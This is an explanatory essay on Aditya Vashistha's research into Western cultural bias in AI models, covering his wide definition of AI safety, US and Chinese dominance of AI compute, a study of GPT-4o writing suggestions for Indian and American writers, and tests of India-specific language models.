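# Aditya Vashistha on AI in the Global South and Western cultural bias

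## Who Vashistha is and what he argues about AI

Aditya Vashistha is an assistant professor of information science at Cornell University, where he leads the Cornell Global AI Initiative. Much of his research is about people technology companies rarely design for, such as community health workers in India and blind users of social media. He argues that the leading AI systems reflect Western values and work better for Westerners than for most of humanity. He and his co-authors have tested parts of this argument, for instance in an experiment on how AI writing suggestions affect Indian and American writers.

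Vashistha earned his PhD in computer science and engineering at the University of Washington. His Bluesky profile lists his fields as HCI4D, social computing, responsible AI and accessibility. HCI4D, short for human-computer interaction for development, is the study of how people in poorer countries use computers and what would serve them better. According to ScholarLink's *Dr. Aditya Vashistha*, a third-party academic profile, the Cornell initiative aims to bring global perspectives into the design and evaluation of AI. The profile also lists Microsoft, Google and Meta among the supporters of his research. Models from Google and Meta are among those he finds too Western.

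In *Safe AI vs. Fair AI with Cornell University's Professor Aditya Vashistha*, an interview with the research arm of the Indian IT company Infosys, he described three strands of his lab's work. The first deals with misinformation and propaganda in low-income communities, and the second with bias against disabled people and against caste, gender and racial minorities. The third covers AI and culture, and how to design AI responsibly for high-stakes fields such as healthcare and education. New India Abroad's *Cornell recognizes Aditya Vashistha with faculty award* gives an example of the third: AI tools for Indian community health workers, who typically have a high school education and brief training. The lab also studies helpful uses of AI. In the interview he mentions its work on using language models to encourage constructive conversation about Islamophobia, homophobia and affirmative action.

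### How a model comes to be Western-centric

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. After the first, long round of training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of material. Part of that material is preference data, which records which of two answers people liked better. Anyone who can download a model can fine-tune it again for a region or a language, and the model they start from is then called the base model. Developers in the Global South (the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia) often work this way. ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, notes that they add data in local languages to open models from companies such as Meta, Google, Alibaba or Mistral. Such a model starts out with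 whatever cultural slant the base model had. Vashistha and his co-authors have tested models made for India to see whether the added data removes that slant.

A Western-centric model gives default answers that reflect the values, references and habits of Western countries, above all the United States. Vashistha thinks this bias enters at every stage, from data collection to the finished application.

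The first is tokenization, in which a program cuts text into short pieces called tokens before a model processes it. Vashistha says that some tokenization algorithms suit Western languages better than agglutinative languages such as Tamil and Turkish, which join many word parts into one long word. A tokenizer fitted mostly to English text may split such a word into many fragments, so that the same sentence takes more computation and each fragment carries less meaning.

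The other mechanism is the preference data. Vashistha said at a June 2026 panel in New York, which Chandran (2026) summarized in *The Great AI Divide* for the news site Rest of World, that many such datasets do not exist for most countries of the Global South, and that many of the existing ones are in English. If the people who rate answers come mostly from a few countries, the model learns those people's idea of a polite refusal or of sensible family advice.

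Representational harm, one of two kinds that can follow, occurs when a system stereotypes a group or leaves it out. On the panel, Vashistha said that early ChatGPT, when asked what a Muslim man looks like, would describe a headscarf and a white beard, and would describe a Hindu man wearing saffron. He added that many models could not show people with disabilities at all. He said these biases have since lessened but remain deeply rooted.

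Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for one group than for another. Vashistha's example is the voice assistants Alexa and Google Home, which he says worked very well for urban white men in the West but not so well for him, with his Indian accent. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025) describes the same kind of gap in language models, which work well for the world's 1.52 billion English speakers but underperform for its 97 million Vietnamese speakers.

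"Culture" also needs defining, because a model can get one part of a culture right and another part wrong. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede pictured culture as an onion. The outermost layer is symbols, meaning the words, clothes and objects that are significant to members of the culture, such as the sari. The next layer is heroes, people whom members admire, such as Mohandas Gandhi, followed by rituals, such as touching an elder's feet in greeting. Values are at the core, for instance the conviction that grown children should take in their aging parents. A visitor can observe the outer layers but has to infer the values, and so does anyone judging a language model. A model may mention saris and Gandhi freely and still answer a question about aging parents based on American assumptions.

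### The 15 percent

In the Infosys interview, Vashistha describes GPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude as Eurocentric and Western-centric. He says they reflect the cultural values of only 15% of the world's population and poorly encode the knowledge, beliefs and rituals of the other 85%.

He often uses this pair of numbers, but not always for the same people. On the Rest of World panel, the 14% or 15% were people in "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. In New India Abroad, the 85% are people with low incomes. These groups overlap a good deal but are not identical. For example, a well-paid engineer in Bangalore belongs to the 85% by culture but not by income.

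The number is roughly right as a count of people. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts the Global South at 88% of the world's population. The Express Tribune's *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?* cites a World Bank figure of 17% for high-income countries, which include non-Western countries such as Japan and Saudi Arabia.

The larger problem is that the 15% figure shows how many people have a stake in whether the models reflect WEIRD societies, but not whether they do. Someone could accept that about 15% of humanity lives in WEIRD societies and still doubt that the models reflect only those societies, or that they reflect a Polish farmer as well as a Californian programmer. Settling this requires comparing the models' answers with what people in different countries believe and do.

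### What he means by safe AI

Vashistha's most distinctive claim in the interview is that a safe AI must cause no quality-of-service harms, as well as being unbiased and fair. He says people often equate safety with those last two qualities alone, but he argues that it is "also about what AI should do". In his view, AI should support everyone, whereas today it supports a small part of the world's population.

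Vashistha's definition can mean two different things. Infosys' *Generative AI for social good*, a written summary of his views from a 2025 summit in Bangalore, explains a quality-of-service harm as a case where a system does not work the same way for all its users. That standard compares groups, whereas "support everyone" sounds more like a minimum that each group should get. The two standards can easily give different results. If a company improves its model in English and leaves the Vietnamese version as it was, the harm grows by the comparative standard but not by the minimum standard, because Vietnamese speakers are no worse off than before. A translation tool that is equally bad in every language meets the comparative standard but fails the minimum one. A regulator who wanted to write Vashistha's definition into a rule would have to choose between them.

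Many people who work on AI safety use the word "safety" much more narrowly. They mean preventing misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. They leave fairness to a different field. The British government drew a similar line in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development and cyberattacks, and not on bias.

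The narrow meaning of "safety" lets people define a failure fairly exactly. A tester can check whether a model gives usable help with a nerve agent, and a developer can hold the model back until it doesn't. The narrow meaning also keeps rare catastrophes from getting lost among many ordinary defects. If uneven quality is a safety failure, then nearly every AI product on sale is unsafe, and the word no longer helps anyone decide which products to stop.

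The narrow meaning leaves out harm that involves neither misuse nor loss of control. A health chatbot that gives sound advice in English but garbled advice in Hindi could pass every test based on that meaning and still hurt people every day. A model that refused all requests would also pass. The two kinds of harm can also overlap. If a safeguard against requests for weapons recipes works in English but fails in a language with little training data, that is both a quality gap between languages and a misuse risk, and a team that tests only in English will overlook both.

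The two meanings of safe AI conflict on some decisions. At the Rest of World panel, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, brought up Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company at first released only to small groups of companies it selected. Someone worried about misuse can see the restricted release as caution. Under a definition that requires safe AI to support everyone, the restriction makes the system less safe, because most of the world gets nothing from it. Applying the wide definition requires some way to weigh preventing misuse against giving people access, and none is offered in the interview.

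Vashistha's use of "safety" varies. On the panel he complained that many safety benchmarks do not account for ableism, although a billion people live with a disability, which fits the wide meaning of the word. A few minutes later he listed "safety, security, fairness, governance" as separate topics.

### Two countries and everyone else

Vashistha (2026) turned from how well AI serves people to who makes decisions about it in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, published in TIME on November 21, 2026. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarizes his argument. AI is entering schools, hospitals and government offices worldwide, but people mostly in the United States and China set the safety standards and largely determine whose values the most advanced models reflect and which languages those models support. He argues that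 the billions of people outside the two countries deserve a say in what AI is for, whose needs it serves and how governments and companies govern it.

He supports this with figures on the inputs to AI. Of the AI computing capacity added worldwide from 2022 to June 2026, about 72% went to the United States, 10% to China and 18% to all other countries combined. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and China accounted for about 70% of the electricity data centers used in 2024. Three quarters of the researchers in a study of NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, worked for employers in the United States or China.

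The computing figures come from a data explorer that the research organization Epoch AI launched on October 27, 2026, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. The explorer uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up and counts the chips that China makes for itself. The American share looks solid, since an earlier Epoch dataset of known computing clusters, *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, also put it at about three quarters as of May 2025. That dataset put China's share at 15%, however, and that share is harder to estimate because of smuggling. In April 2026, Epoch's median estimate was that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power.

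The essay's figures understate Vashistha's case on this point. They are shares by location, and ownership matters more to an argument about who decides. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they may well own some of the computing power located in other countries. The remaining 18% by location is also not the Global South's share. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings.

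The figure on researchers comes from a Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 40.6% of top AI researchers worked in China in 2025 and 34.2% in the United States. In 2022 the shares were 27.1% and 46.4%. The two countries' combined share rose only from 73.5% to 74.8%, so the rest of the world lost very little ground. The big change was that China overtook the United States. The study counts people who publish at an academic conference, which is an imperfect guide to who builds the leading commercial models, since companies leave much of that work unpublished.

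The essay divides the world differently from the Infosys interview. The interview separated the West from everyone else and counted China among the 85% whom the models serve badly. In the essay, China is one of the two powers that decide, while France and Canada are on the outside with Kenya and Indonesia. Both divisions can be real, since one concerns whose culture the models carry and the other concerns who controls the means to build them, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The United States received 72% of new computing power, which shows who can train the largest models but not whose values those models express. If researchers' nationality determined those values, one would expect the models to express more Chinese values each year.

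At the June panel, the moderator asked Vashistha about the risks of having only American and Chinese AI systems, and he answered that AI is designed by and for WEIRD societies. China is not a WEIRD society, so his answer left open whether a Chinese model serves a user in Lagos or Dhaka any better than an American one, or just carries different foreign assumptions.

Vashistha argues on moral grounds that the outsiders should have a voice in AI because they live with it. Winter-Levy, on the same panel, focused on their bargaining power. He thought it very difficult for countries to build sovereign models, given the cost and the continued need for American chips. He preferred that they trade what the United States and China need, such as critical minerals or a place in the chip supply chain, for lasting guarantees of access to the best models. Such access would give a country a better model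 but might not change whose values the model carries. Winter-Levy also allowed for a less bleak outcome, in which open models somewhat behind the best ones turn out to be good enough for most purposes. When asked whether the AI summit in India in February 2026 had offered a third way between Washington and Beijing, Vashistha said it was too soon to say. He said the summit's big achievement was to get governments, companies and civil society into one room to talk about the Global South.

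## An experiment with Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested whether a model's Western habits spread to the people who use it. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write short texts in English, some with suggestions from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and some without. With the suggestions, the two countries' texts became modestly more alike. The authors also claim that Americans gained more from the tool and that the results are evidence of "AI colonialism", but the data support those claims much less well.

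### The setup

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The researchers kept only those who were born in India or the United States and had always lived there. In a short survey, the two groups differed on eight of ten personal values, such as tradition and power.

Each person wrote four texts of at least 50 words, one for each layer of Hofstede's cultural onion. Three were about a favorite food, a favorite public figure and a favorite festival. The fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave, which was meant to bring out values.

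Participants were randomly assigned to write with inline suggestions (36 Indians and 29 Americans) or without them (24 Indians and 29 Americans). Each suggestion was up to ten words of grey text that appeared after the cursor. Writers could press Tab to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. After accepting one, they had to type at least one character before the next appeared, so nobody could produce an essay by holding down Tab.

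The researchers did not ask GPT-4o for American suggestions. They tried adding the instruction "Give American suggestions" in a trial run, but the pattern stayed the same. With or without it, the model started with Western suggestions and switched to Indian ones once the writer had typed something Indian.

### How much more alike the essays became

The main measure is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, here 3,072, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in space, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

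The researchers compared every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when both writers worked alone and 0.54 when both had AI. They measured the size of this difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. The result was 0.44, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-assisted essays would be more alike than a random unassisted pair about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

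This score cannot show which group moved toward the other. So the researchers compared AI-assisted Indians with unassisted Americans, and found their writing more alike than when neither group used AI, with a d of 0.22. For AI-assisted Americans and unassisted Indians, d was 0.12. The researchers conclude that the AI mostly pulled Indians toward American writing, but they did not test whether the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 could be due to chance.

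They also trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to guess whether an Indian or an American wrote an essay. It was right 90.6% of the time on unassisted essays and 83.5% on AI-assisted ones. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Indians wrote 36 of the 65 AI-assisted emails, so always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, and the classifier barely did better. This result is especially telling because a request for leave doesn't mention things like biryani or Diwali that would reveal the writer's nationality.

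The AI's corrections to the Indians' English can't fully explain the results. The researchers ran all the essays through a grammar checker and found that errors fell by a similar amount in both groups, and that the fall was statistically significant only for the Americans.

The paper gives lexical diversity, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, as an example of a change in style. Indians writing alone scored lower than Americans (d = 0.41). With AI, the gap disappeared because the Indians' score rose while the Americans' stayed the same. This is an odd example of a loss, since many teachers would call a more varied vocabulary an improvement.

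### Pizza, Christmas and Diwali

Most Indians ignored GPT-4o's first suggestions, which were always pizza or sushi for the food, always Christmas for the festival and almost always a Westerner for the celebrity. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 AI-assisted Indian essays on food and in none of the 24 unassisted ones. Christmas was named by 12.5% of Indians (three people) without AI and 13.9% (five people) with it. There is little sign in the data of what the paper's opening cartoon shows, where someone who means to name the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan sees "Sylvester Stallone" in grey and accepts it.

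The reported share of Indians who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% without AI to 44% with it. The 44% looks like a counting error. It is 16 out of 36, and the appendix lists 16 different Indian names for the AI group. Several people chose the same name, and counting people instead of names gives 23 out of 36, or 64%. On that count, Indians with AI chose Indian figures more often than those without. Five of those with AI chose Shah Rukh Khan, and two chose Stallone.

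AI changed how people described their subjects more than which subjects they chose. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used AI, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". A writer without AI explained that they cook biryani Malabar style, with nutmeg, and eat it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. A writer with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices".

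The authors say that the AI-assisted essays lacked details such as firecrackers and regional kinds of biryani. But the AI-assisted Diwali essay they print mentions fireworks, and the biryani essay mentions the Hyderabadi kind. They don't report how many essays lost such details, so the examples only illustrate what flattening can look like.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a similar split between wording and substance in entries to contests on Kaggle, a data science site. The entries' literal code has become more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that the approaches behind it have.

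### Who gained more speed

Indians took 35% less time per task with AI and Americans 30% less, but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant. The gain in words per second was, if anything, slightly larger for Indians. Neither measure shows the "greater efficiency gains for Americans compared to Indians" that the abstract describes.

The claim rests on writing speed per accepted suggestion. Because Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw and Americans 19%, the researchers divided each writer's words per second by the number of suggestions that writer had accepted. Americans scored higher on this measure, which the researchers connect to quality-of-service harm.

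This calculation wrongly attributes all of a writer's speed to the suggestions, even though the writer typed some of the words unaided. If two people each write 60 words in two minutes, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts five, the first scores two and a half times as high, even though both wrote equally fast and their speeds without AI are unknown. The Americans in this study accepted fewer suggestions and were also faster without AI, so they would tend to score higher even if each suggestion helped both groups equally. The data do show that Indians used more suggestions to get a similar gain, but not that each suggestion helped them less.

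### How much 118 people can show

Comparing every essay with every other produces thousands of scores from few people. The significance test for the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 treats 6,960 pairs as separate observations, but a single essay can appear in 36 of them. If one American writes a strange essay about food, all of that essay's pairs score low together. This overlap doesn't affect the averages, but it makes the p-values (the chance of seeing a gap this large if there were no real difference) far too small. Reshuffling people between the AI and no-AI groups, rather than pairs of essays, would have given a valid test. The rise of 0.06 may well remain significant under such a test, but the smaller contrast between 0.22 and 0.12, on which the claim of Westernization depends, is less likely to.

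The statistics clearly fail in another part of the paper. The authors report that Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, with p < 0.001 and a large effect size. They take this as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less well. They got these numbers with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing data and recalculating the percentage for each. They drew 100 samples per country, then ran a t-test that treated each country's 100 percentages as new observations. Drawing 1,000 samples would have made the p-value even smaller without adding any participants.

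The proper test, which is this reference's own calculation, compares the difference between the two groups with its standard error, the typical amount by which chance would move it. The spread of each group's bootstrap percentages is itself that group's standard error, 4.2 points for Indians and 4.8 for Americans. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 4.2² + 4.8², or about 6.4 points. The observed difference is 4.1 points, well within what chance would produce, so there is no good evidence that Indians modified suggestions more often. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the experiment with 73 Indians and 76 Americans, again using GPT-4o, and also found similar modification rates in the two groups.

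The email result is more reliable. Each person wrote only one email, so the emails are independent. Accuracy fell from 82.9% on 53 emails to 60% on 65, a drop of nearly three standard errors by this reference's rough calculation.

Embedding similarity also seems to be a fair measure here. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) showed that a change in text length can look like a change in content when measured this way. They found this risk mainly in studies that follow texts over time or use unsuitable embedding models. Agarwal and colleagues used a commercial embedding model to compare essays of similar length from a single period, and Liu and Shu rated no study of that type as at risk.

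### American style or machine style

Even if the convergence is real, GPT-4o's Western slant may not be the cause. Indians took more text from the model, and people who copy more from the same source will change their writing more, whatever the source's culture. AI text made up 53% of Indians' essays, compared with 42% of Americans'. Gao and colleagues found an even wider gap, 44% compared with 18%.

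Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier use is a finding, not a flaw. They argue that trust in AI differs between cultures, and that adjusting for this difference would hide the harm the difference does. This is a good answer about what happens when Indians use such a tool, but it doesn't help explain why it happens.

A second possibility is that AI moves everyone's writing toward a generic machine style. AI made Indians' essays more like other Indians' (d = 0.26) and Americans' more like other Americans' (d = 0.33), and a pull toward American writing would not obviously have that effect on Americans. The authors answer that AI increased the similarity between Indians' and Americans' essays by more (d = 0.44), and that Indians' writing shifted further than Americans'. But a machine style somewhat closer to American writing would produce the same pattern.

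Research on newer models suggests that much of the change in people's writing is toward the AI's own style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays from 2021. All three models pushed the essays in the same direction, into a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays. Americans lose some of their own voice too. In a separate trial with 100 native English speakers in the United States, heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

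AI also makes personal characteristics other than nationality harder to detect. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Sourati and colleagues had three older models rewrite thousands of texts, after which programs were six percentage points worse, on average, at identifying authors' personal characteristics. Agarwal and colleagues' classifier lost a similar amount, seven points.

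But a model's cultural slant does matter. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) showed this by varying the slant of AI drafts. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 Americans wrote emails to a supervisor in their own language. Each person wrote one email without AI, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. The direct draft cut the Japanese writers' count by 3.7, and the apologetic one raised the Americans' by 4.9. Drafts that fit the writer's own culture changed the count by about half a marker or less.

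The researchers picked the most contrasting drafts they could find, so everyday effects are probably smaller. On average, at least 85% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, so it is less surprising that the emails shared its style. Sakai and colleagues also found that the models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English. Agarwal and colleagues tested only English, and an Indian writing in Hindi or Tamil might encounter a different bias.

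Together, these studies suggest that people end up close to whatever the model offers, and that GPT-4o's English output was partly American and partly unlike anyone's. Estimating the proportions requires a second model with a different slant, and a later writing study used an Indian model.

### "AI colonialism" and the feedback loop

Agarwal and colleagues call their results "concrete evidence of AI colonialism". By this they mean that Western companies take data and cheap labeling work from poorer countries, build products around Western norms and sell those products back, gaining influence over culture without political or military control. They consider their finding more worrying than bias inside a model, because the model changed what people wrote even though a human approved every word. They add that writing shapes thinking, so regular exposure to Western suggestions could lead people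 to see their own culture as inferior.

The experiment doesn't support all of these claims. It measured four short texts per participant, written in one sitting, and did not check what anyone thought or how anyone wrote afterward. The authors say that such models "alter cultural preferences", but the Indians' choices of festival and public figure don't support that, and the only evidence on food is three choices of sushi. In Sakai and colleagues' study, Americans became apologetic when given an apologetic draft, which shows that the mechanism does not require a colonial relationship.

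A defender could reply that colonialism concerns who gets to set the default, and that no Japanese company is rewriting America's office email. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is the ownership of computing power and models, which the experiment did not study. The experiment does show that defaults influence how people write. One of the authors' more specific predictions, that Western-biased email tools could make people too blunt with their superiors, also has some support, because the direct drafts made Japanese emails blunter.

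Vashistha and his coauthors also predict a feedback loop in which people accept Western suggestions, more online text follows Western norms, and companies train new models on that text, making the models even more Western. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones, so the bias could persist in the small models after a company has fixed the large one.

Only the first step has direct support from the experiment. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) offers some evidence for it outside the laboratory, reporting that researchers' native languages have left fainter traces in their abstracts since language models arrived. For the last step, *Culture in the Code* (2026), an essay that warns of an AI monoculture, cites work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text gradually lose the variety of the original data. But losing variety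 is different from becoming more Western, and training on essays that are half human should have a weaker effect than training on purely AI-generated text. Developers can also break the loop by filtering or rebalancing their training data.

If the loop were already strong, it should be visible in what people write. Sakai and colleagues found that Japanese and American emails written without AI still differed clearly in 2026. Liu and Shu looked for convergence after ChatGPT's release in six million comments from two political forums on Reddit and 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. After accounting for text length, they found no jump in similarity within either political camp or on Stack Exchange's technical sites, where people can ask ChatGPT instead. However, the Reddit and Stack Exchange texts are in English, and neither study compared countries over time,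 so both could have missed a slow drift of Indian writing toward American norms.

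## Tests of whether models made for India reflect Indian culture

Developers have built several language models for Indian users, and some are promoted as a better fit with Indian culture. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026), which Vashistha co-authored, tested six of these Indic models and concluded that they match Indian values and customs no better than global models do. The conclusion holds up well for knowledge of Indian customs, but the detailed scores on values are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests.

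### The four tests

The Indic models were Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra. The global models were GPT-4o and five smaller models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families. Four of the Indic models are fine-tuned versions of models in the global group, so the researchers could see what fine-tuning changed.

The researchers tested values and practices separately, following Hofstede's cultural onion. The first values test uses ten questions from the World Values Survey, which covers about 120 countries. The answers place each country on two scales, one running from traditional to secular and the other from a focus on survival to a focus on self-expression. On the resulting map, most of the models were farther from India than the average American is. The second test uses 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's global attitudes surveys on which Indian and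 American opinion differs.

To test the models on cultural practices, the researchers took 46 multiple-choice questions about India and 20 about the United States from a quiz called CulturalBench. One question is which god Hindus worship as a monkey. In the last test, NormAd, the models read descriptions of social situations, 29 of them Indian, and judge whether someone behaved acceptably.

### How far the models lean toward American opinion

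For each Pew question, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options with the shares of Indians and Americans who chose them. Each comparison gives a similarity between 0 and 1. They then calculated a normalized alignment score:

score = (similarity to Indian answers − similarity to US answers) ÷ (1 − similarity between Indian and US answers)

The numerator shows which country the model is closer to. The denominator is the largest lead either country could have, given how much the two countries agree. A model that answered exactly like Americans would score −1, one that answered exactly like Indians would score +1, and one equally close to both would score 0.

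Suppose a model's similarity is 0.55 to Indian answers and 0.65 to American ones, and the Indian and American answers have a similarity of 0.50 to each other. The score is (0.55 − 0.65) / 0.50 = −0.20, a 20% tilt toward the United States. Sarvam-M's actual tilt toward the United States was 22%.

The score shows which way a model leans but not how close it is to either country. For that one needs the average similarities, which the authors give in an appendix:

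| Indic model | Similarity to Indian answers | Similarity to US answers | Base model (India / US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarvam-M | 0.44 | 0.55 | Mistral 3.1 (0.33 / 0.43) |
| Krutrim-2 | 0.35 | 0.46 | none tested |
| Nanda | 0.54 | 0.61 | none tested |
| Airavata | 0.58 | 0.59 | Llama 2 (0.47 / 0.51) |
| Gajendra | 0.61 | 0.61 | Llama 2 (0.47 / 0.51) |
| Aryabhatta | 0.59 | 0.57 | Gemma (0.23 / 0.34) |

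Three of the six Indic models lean clearly toward the United States, and the other three hardly lean at all. According to the abstract, an American respondent is a closer proxy for Indian values than any Indic model. This holds on the World Values Survey map but not on the Pew questions, where the similarity between Americans and Indians is 0.48 and four of the six models are closer to Indians than that.

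Fine-tuning also brought all four adapted models closer to Indian opinion than their base models. It brought them closer to American opinion too, which is why Sarvam-M leans about as much as Mistral does. One possible reason is that the fine-tuned models spread their probability more evenly over the answers. Because people disagree, a model that does this will somewhat resemble almost any population, while a model that puts all its probability on one option will resemble none. Airavata and Gajendra scored close to chance on NormAd, so their high similarity to Indians may not reflect any understanding of India.

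### What fine-tuning did to knowledge of customs

Sarvam-M answered 79% of CulturalBench's Indian questions correctly, compared with 81% for its base model. Airavata and Gajendra also did worse than their base model, while Aryabhatta did three points better than its own. The paper marks even the two-point drop as statistically significant, but it counts every answer separately after asking each question 120 times with the options in different orders. Two points is about one question out of 46. We can safely conclude that fine-tuning added no visible knowledge of Indian customs, which is still a poor result for models made for India.

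The drop on NormAd was much larger. When the question named only the country, Mistral was right on 61% of the Indian situations and Sarvam-M on 35%. Guessing would give 33%. The difference is seven or eight questions out of 29, which is harder to attribute to chance. In one situation, a guest passes the salt with her left hand. Sarvam-M called this acceptable, and Mistral correctly did not.

But the fine-tuning seems to have made Sarvam-M worse at applying a rule to a case, which is a more general problem than not knowing about India. In the easiest version of the test, which states the custom outright (for example, that people avoid eating with their left hand), accuracy still fell from 78% to 64% on the Indian situations and from 88% to 77% on the American ones.

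The authors also stress that every model did better on CulturalBench's American questions than on its Indian ones. This is weaker evidence, because the American questions may be easier. The comparisons with base models avoid this problem, since both models answer the same questions.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology got the opposite result in a pilot, *Inspect India Evals* (2026). Sarvam-M scored 60% on Indian knowledge, while four global open models scored between 10% and 30%. But each model answered only five questions, and the gap between the best and worst model was not statistically significant. The questions were mostly about civics, such as the constitution and farm price supports. The ministry also did not test Mistral, so the pilot can't show what the fine-tuning added.

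A much larger test of a newer model supports the findings of *Fluent but Foreign*. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 534 questions about Indian culture drawn from textbooks and exam guides. In English, Sarvam 30B got 44% right, GPT-5.4 Mini 61% and Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open model of similar size, 65%. The gap between Sarvam 30B and Gemma 4 was wider in Hindi, where they got 36% and 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in English at 76%, but it had an advantage because the researchers used it to write and check the questions.

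### Prompts and training data

Agarwal and colleagues tried several prompts to see whether the models knew more about India than their American defaults showed, and called the gains negligible. On CulturalBench, a cue about Indian identity narrowed the average accuracy gap between American and Indian questions from 16.1 to 14.4 points. A prompt that mixed languages narrowed it to 14.0, but mostly made the models worse overall. Sarvam-M's accuracy on Indian questions fell from 79% to 55%.

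On the Pew questions, prompting in Hindi had more than a "negligible" effect on two models. Sarvam-M's lean toward American answers shrank from 0.11 to 0.05 in raw similarity, and Nanda's shifted from 0.07 toward American answers to 0.01 toward Indian ones. Krutrim-2's results didn't change.

Newer models' answers depend a lot on how the question is asked. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four large models in seven languages, covering 13 groups of respondents from countries such as India, Egypt and Kenya. They measured how far each prompt moved a model from its default English answers toward the local ones, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. For GPT-5.4, asking in the local language moved the answers by −0.005 on average, slightly away from the local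 ones. Adding that the user came from the country moved them by 0.007, and asking the model to predict how someone from the country would answer moved them by 0.073.

For India, with prompts in Hindi, asking for a prediction improved results by 0.108 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.093 with GPT-5.4. The gain was 0.042 with the Chinese model Qwen3, 0.032 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.031 with Airavata. Each gain is measured from the model's own starting point, so the figures don't show which model came closest to Indian opinion. But they suggest that some leading models contain a fair amount of information about Indian opinion that they don't use by default. GPT-5.4 still made mistakes, such as greatly overstating Indians' trust in institutions.

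The same study provides partial evidence on whether Chinese models fit the rest of the world better. By the average distance between a model's default answers and those of the 13 groups, the Chinese model Qwen3 did about as well as the others. Its distance was 0.32, compared with 0.31 for Claude, 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and 0.37 for Gemini.

Models can also misrepresent Indian culture in stories even when they answer direct questions about it correctly. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, describes a study by Bhagat and colleagues in which expert annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of AI-written stories about Indian identities. Yet the models correctly answered about 77% of direct questions on the same material in English. Rathore's own experiment, on three Indian storytelling traditions, found that stories by Claude and Gemini differed more from the originals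 when the prompts were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali than in English. However, Rathore compared the stories with English translations, using an embedding model built for English, so a story in Bengali could score badly whatever it contained.

*Fluent but Foreign* suggests that the Indic models' main problem is their training data. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction data into Indian languages and added little original Hindi, such as 6,000 how-to articles, a tiny amount compared with the base models' mostly Western training text. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, also write that most models learn from translations of English data.

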